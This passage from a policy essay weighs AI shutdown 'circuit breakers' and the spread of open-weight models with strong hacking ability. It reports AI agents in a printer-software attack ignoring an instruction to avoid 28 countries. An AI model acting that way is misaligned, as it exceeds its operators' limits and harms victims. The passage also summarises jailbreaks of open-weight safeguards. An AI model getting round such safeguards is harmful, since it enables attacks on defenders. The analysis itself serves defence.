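If the possible harm is $10 billion and a shutdown would cost $2 billion, leaders should wait until they are more than 20% sure the emergency is real. If a good fallback reduces the cost of the shutdown to $200 million, they should act once they are more than 2% sure. They can then act earlier, while the evidence is still weak and there is more harm left to prevent.

Gruetzemacher says this benefit applies only to an AI that resists, because automatic breakers trip without anyone's authorization. But people decide whether to install a breaker, where to set its threshold and whether to leave it on. Building owners sometimes shut off sprinklers, and a company that loses millions whenever its breaker trips will be tempted to turn it off.

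The June withdrawal is weak evidence of whether preparation changes decisions. Anthropic had a fallback and complied within hours, but the law left it no choice. Its reported refusal to withdraw the model voluntarily suggests that having a fallback was not enough to change the company's decision, at least when it thought the alarm was false.

### False alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate breaker will mostly trip by mistake. Suppose an emergency happens once every 20 years and the breaker detects 99% of them. On any other day, it has a 0.1% chance of tripping by mistake. That produces about 0.37 false trips a year and 0.05 correct ones, so only 12% of trips are correct.

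By the same rule, this breaker is worthwhile only if a shutdown costs less than 12% of the harm it prevents. With $10 billion at stake, it would prevent about $495 million of harm a year on average. Its trips would cost about $830 million a year without a good fallback, but only $83 million with one. An automatic breaker may therefore be worth having only with a good fallback.

False alarms are most dangerous when the response is drastic. Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic breakers that shut down power or other critical infrastructure, because a mistake could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. For AI services, a company could start with a step that is easy to reverse, such as slowing one group of agents, and require a person's approval for anything larger.

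### Political misuse

A government could also use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic had wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some people saw the June order as further punishment, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme concern about national security.

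Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The government had a specific report to act on and lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which is consistent with a real security concern. But a government trying to force a company to cooperate might have done the same. Because the letter gave no details, outsiders had no good way to tell which motive was behind the order.

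The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this process in some respects by requiring the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determine that an incident had occurred and report to Congress. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the warning in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". However, the Act defines an incident broadly enough to cover minor misbehavior, and all three officials serve the same president. A fast, independent review after the shutdown would be a stronger check and would not delay the response to a real emergency.

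Preparation makes this problem slightly worse. If a good fallback means few people notice a shutdown, a government will face less political backlash for an unjustified one. Companies and governments should therefore develop the fallback and the legal checks together.

### When people depend on a model too much to switch it off

Shutting down an AI system costs more as businesses come to depend on it. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a $10 billion disaster justifies a shutdown that costs up to $1 billion. If the shutdown would cost $500 million this year, leaders should order it. If businesses then dismiss the staff who used to do the work, and the cost rises to $2 billion, the same risk no longer justifies a shutdown, even though the AI is no safer.

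Gruetzemacher calls an extreme version of this "slow capture", in which people gradually lose their skills and their ability to oversee AI systems until they can no longer collectively decide to switch them off. This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake, because each business may save money by removing its own backup while assuming that others have kept theirs.

The Fable 5 withdrawal was an easy test in this respect because customers had used the model for three days and a similar one was ready to replace it. Withdrawing every advanced model at once, after years of use, would be much harder because most of the possible replacements would be withdrawn too.

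Companies can find out how much they depend on an AI model by practicing without it. A hospital or bank could run one department on its fallback for an hour, then for a day, and record which tasks fail. Developers could help by keeping an older model available with enough spare capacity. The drills would reduce productivity somewhat, but they would keep staff familiar with the work they would have to take over.

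## Preparing the systems at risk when a model cannot be recalled: Project Glasswing and open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them.

The developer can still weaken the model before releasing it, and everyone else can harden the systems that attackers might target with it. Most of the evidence so far is about hacking. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

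### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

A company that hosts a model controls the computers that every request passes through, so it can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban a user, repair a safeguard that somebody has got past, or switch the model off. A developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Rollback also fails, because nobody has to install a safer version if the developer publishes one, and people who want the dangerous version will keep it.

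Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard is part of the weights, so every copy includes it, but anyone with the weights can often train it away. Retraining isn't always necessary. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's experience.

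A developer can still stage a release before publishing the weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had given defenders a longer head start with one of its own models.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

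On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps without any safeguards.

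Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, a program that gave early access to organizations that could fix important software. About 50 partners had access at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including organizations in power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

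Choosing partners by reach makes sense because one fix from Microsoft or Apple can protect everyone who installs it. But Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations would need the most advanced tools, which is at least a thousand times as many as had joined.

The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues count as one such model.

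### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first few weeks, but it gives no total for how many they had fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

More figures are available for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In the table, the May figures come from Anthropic and cover only flaws rated high or critical. The November figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and cover flaws of every severity.

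| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws | 2 November, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a possible flaw | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| People check it | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| They confirm it is real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | about 530 | 5,087 |
| Anthropic records a fix | 75 | 217 |

The stages do not always happen in order, because some maintainers ask for reports that nobody has checked. Severity ratings were less reliable than the findings. Of the 1,587 real flaws in May, reviewers agreed that 1,094 were serious.

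Checking and patching flaws had become harder than finding them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company did not have enough people to check its findings. Open-source maintainers were also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, and used a public Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

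The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 217 fixes as evidence of failure. That number is almost certainly too low. VulnCheck has tracked 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalog of known flaws) that it attributes to Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later tally of 629 fixes. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. But even 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

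VulnCheck has a stronger point about quality. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, which leaves maintainers to check its findings. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor issues and had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's 94% accuracy rate in November applies to findings that outside reviewers had checked, so it is a poor guide to how many unchecked reports will be useful.

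VulnCheck also counts about 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. Duplicates waste effort, but they also suggest that other people, possibly including attackers, are finding the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites such rediscovery as a reason to shorten the time maintainers have before Anthropic makes a serious flaw public. From January 2027, they will have 30 days instead of 90. The shorter deadline puts more pressure on slow companies, but it could expose users if a volunteer cannot finish a repair in time.

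### From a published fix to a protected computer

A fix protects people only after they install it. Until then, publishing it can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Security researchers call the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines the patch gap.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how well GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published as code but not yet sent to users. With only $1,000 worth of computing, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. A person who merely opened the attacker's web page could lose files and saved passwords.

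An attacker may not need to see the fix to exploit a flaw. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that attackers were trying to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs most websites, 12 hours before a fix came out. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw after learning roughly what it was about. Maintainers often keep a flaw secret among a small group while they repair it, which becomes much riskier if a rumor is enough to reveal the flaw.

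Ezra and Zhang, writing for an investment firm, also describe a large attack that used an open-weight model. On 31 August, one person directed several hundred AI agents at software that schools and offices use to manage printers. The agents exploited two flaws that had become public four days earlier. Starting from nothing, they broke into a first victim in less than four hours. When the main attack began the next morning, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. An organization that installed updates once a month could easily have been attacked before it fixed the flaws.

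### How much time defenders have

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare for an ability they can already see. In October 2026, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On Epoch's index of that ability, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Mythos Preview scored 165. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

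In July, AISI had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that an earlier Z.ai model matched the hacking ability of a Claude model released four months before it. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in early December.

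Epoch's figure overstates how long defenders had, because it measures back from October. Attackers could already download GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot, another Chinese company, then released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well in three simulated networks as a closed model from June. Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long defenders had in 2026.

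Suppose that the share of computers without a particular fix halves every two months. After t months, the share still exposed is

(1/2)^(t/2)

After six months, 12.5% of computers are still exposed. After three months, about 35% are, so halving the lag from six months to three nearly triples the number exposed. These figures are for a fix that is available on the first day. The next table adds a delay for checking the flaw and writing the fix.

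| Time until the fix is available | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 5 months | Exposed after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 18% | 13% |
| 1 month | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 3 months | 100% | 50% | 35% |

With a five-month lag, the number of exposed computers falls by half if a maintainer takes one month instead of three to write a fix. A two-week delay before releasing weights, like Z.ai's, reduces the number by only about 15%. Two weeks is also no longer than maintainers typically took to write one serious fix.

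Real patching begins at roughly the speed in this example but then slows down. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Steady halving would have left under 2%. Some of the remaining flaws are probably in systems that are hard to update. Anthropic's new disclosure policy makes an exception for critical infrastructure because it is hard to update.

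An attacker who needs only one way in can succeed even when few computers lack a fix. If an office has 100 computers and each has an independent 2% chance of lacking the fix, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Anthropic therefore also recommends protections that do not depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs. Dividing a network into separate sections would keep an attacker who gets into one computer from reaching the rest.

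### Removing hacking material from a model's training

A developer can also reduce the hazard itself, much as a chemical company can store less of a dangerous chemical. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous version.

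The removal therefore canceled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous version. AISI's comparison with Claude Mythos 5 also suggests that the removal had a limited effect, since the filtered model still matched a system that Anthropic makes available only to trusted organizations. Results on the simulated networks do not show how either model would perform against a well-defended company, and neither model completed the hardest network.

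Removing dangerous material from the training data may be harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training small models without text on dangerous biology and then trying to teach them the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after training had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of dangerous biology text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or let them search for it.

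The same method will probably work less well against hacking. Biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge, but finding a software flaw takes many of the same skills as repairing one, so a developer that removed them all would have a poor coding model. Hacking agents can also look up published techniques as they work. If a rival developer doesn't filter, attackers can use its model instead.

### The case for releasing the weights

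Open-weight models also help defenders. An organization can run one without sending its code to an AI company, and can adapt it to its own systems. They can also cost less to use. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Some safety research also requires access to model weights.

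Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to restricted programs like Glasswing. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners did not include most of the organizations that attackers might target, and the schools that lost control of their printer software were unlikely candidates for partnership.

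An open-weight model also reduces dependence on any one company. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers, so such a copy could have served as a fallback when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. It would keep working even if the developer went bankrupt or released a bad update.

The main reply is that giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws helps attackers more than defenders as long as repair remains slow. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to repair it and persuade people to install the repair, which is where Glasswing has been slowest. Models that write and test fixes could reduce the attackers' advantage, and many of Glasswing's partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches.

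In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become available as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible change. Then a rush of critical flaws appeared in widely used software, in what people called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and disruptive adjustment.

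Attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic, which gives Lambert some support. But publicly known flaws often have fixes, so the low number could mean that the defense worked. The count also leaves out thousands of flaws that are still secret, and attacks like the one on printer software, which can do great damage using flaws that Glasswing never found.

Holding a model back for five months cannot stop the ability from spreading, but in the example above it protects half to four-fifths of computers before attackers can download something similar. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June that open-weight progress had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. The actual benefit depends on how quickly people check flaws, repair them and install the fixes, and so far the checking and repair have taken much of the time.

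### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues described this general approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), two years before Glasswing. They argued that controlling who has an AI ability becomes less practical as more developers can build it, so society should also reduce the harm the ability does once it is widespread. They divided the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it when someone attempts it, and those that remedy the damage afterwards.

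In the case of hacking, prosecuting attackers helps avoid harmful use, patches and stronger logins defend against it, and backups and emergency response teams remedy the damage. Remedies matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones because nobody can cut off an attacker's access to an open-weight model.

Most of the work since then has been defensive. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster AI-enabled attacks. AISI began publishing estimates of the lag, which it describes as preparation time. Anthropic plans to shift Glasswing's support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

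Remedies have received less attention, but they need more. In October, the number of incidents strained emergency response teams, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Lambert. More teams would help, but schools and small businesses also need the same separate, tested backups that protect against a faulty agent. Backups don't help with stolen data, and an organization can limit how much is stolen only by keeping less of it.
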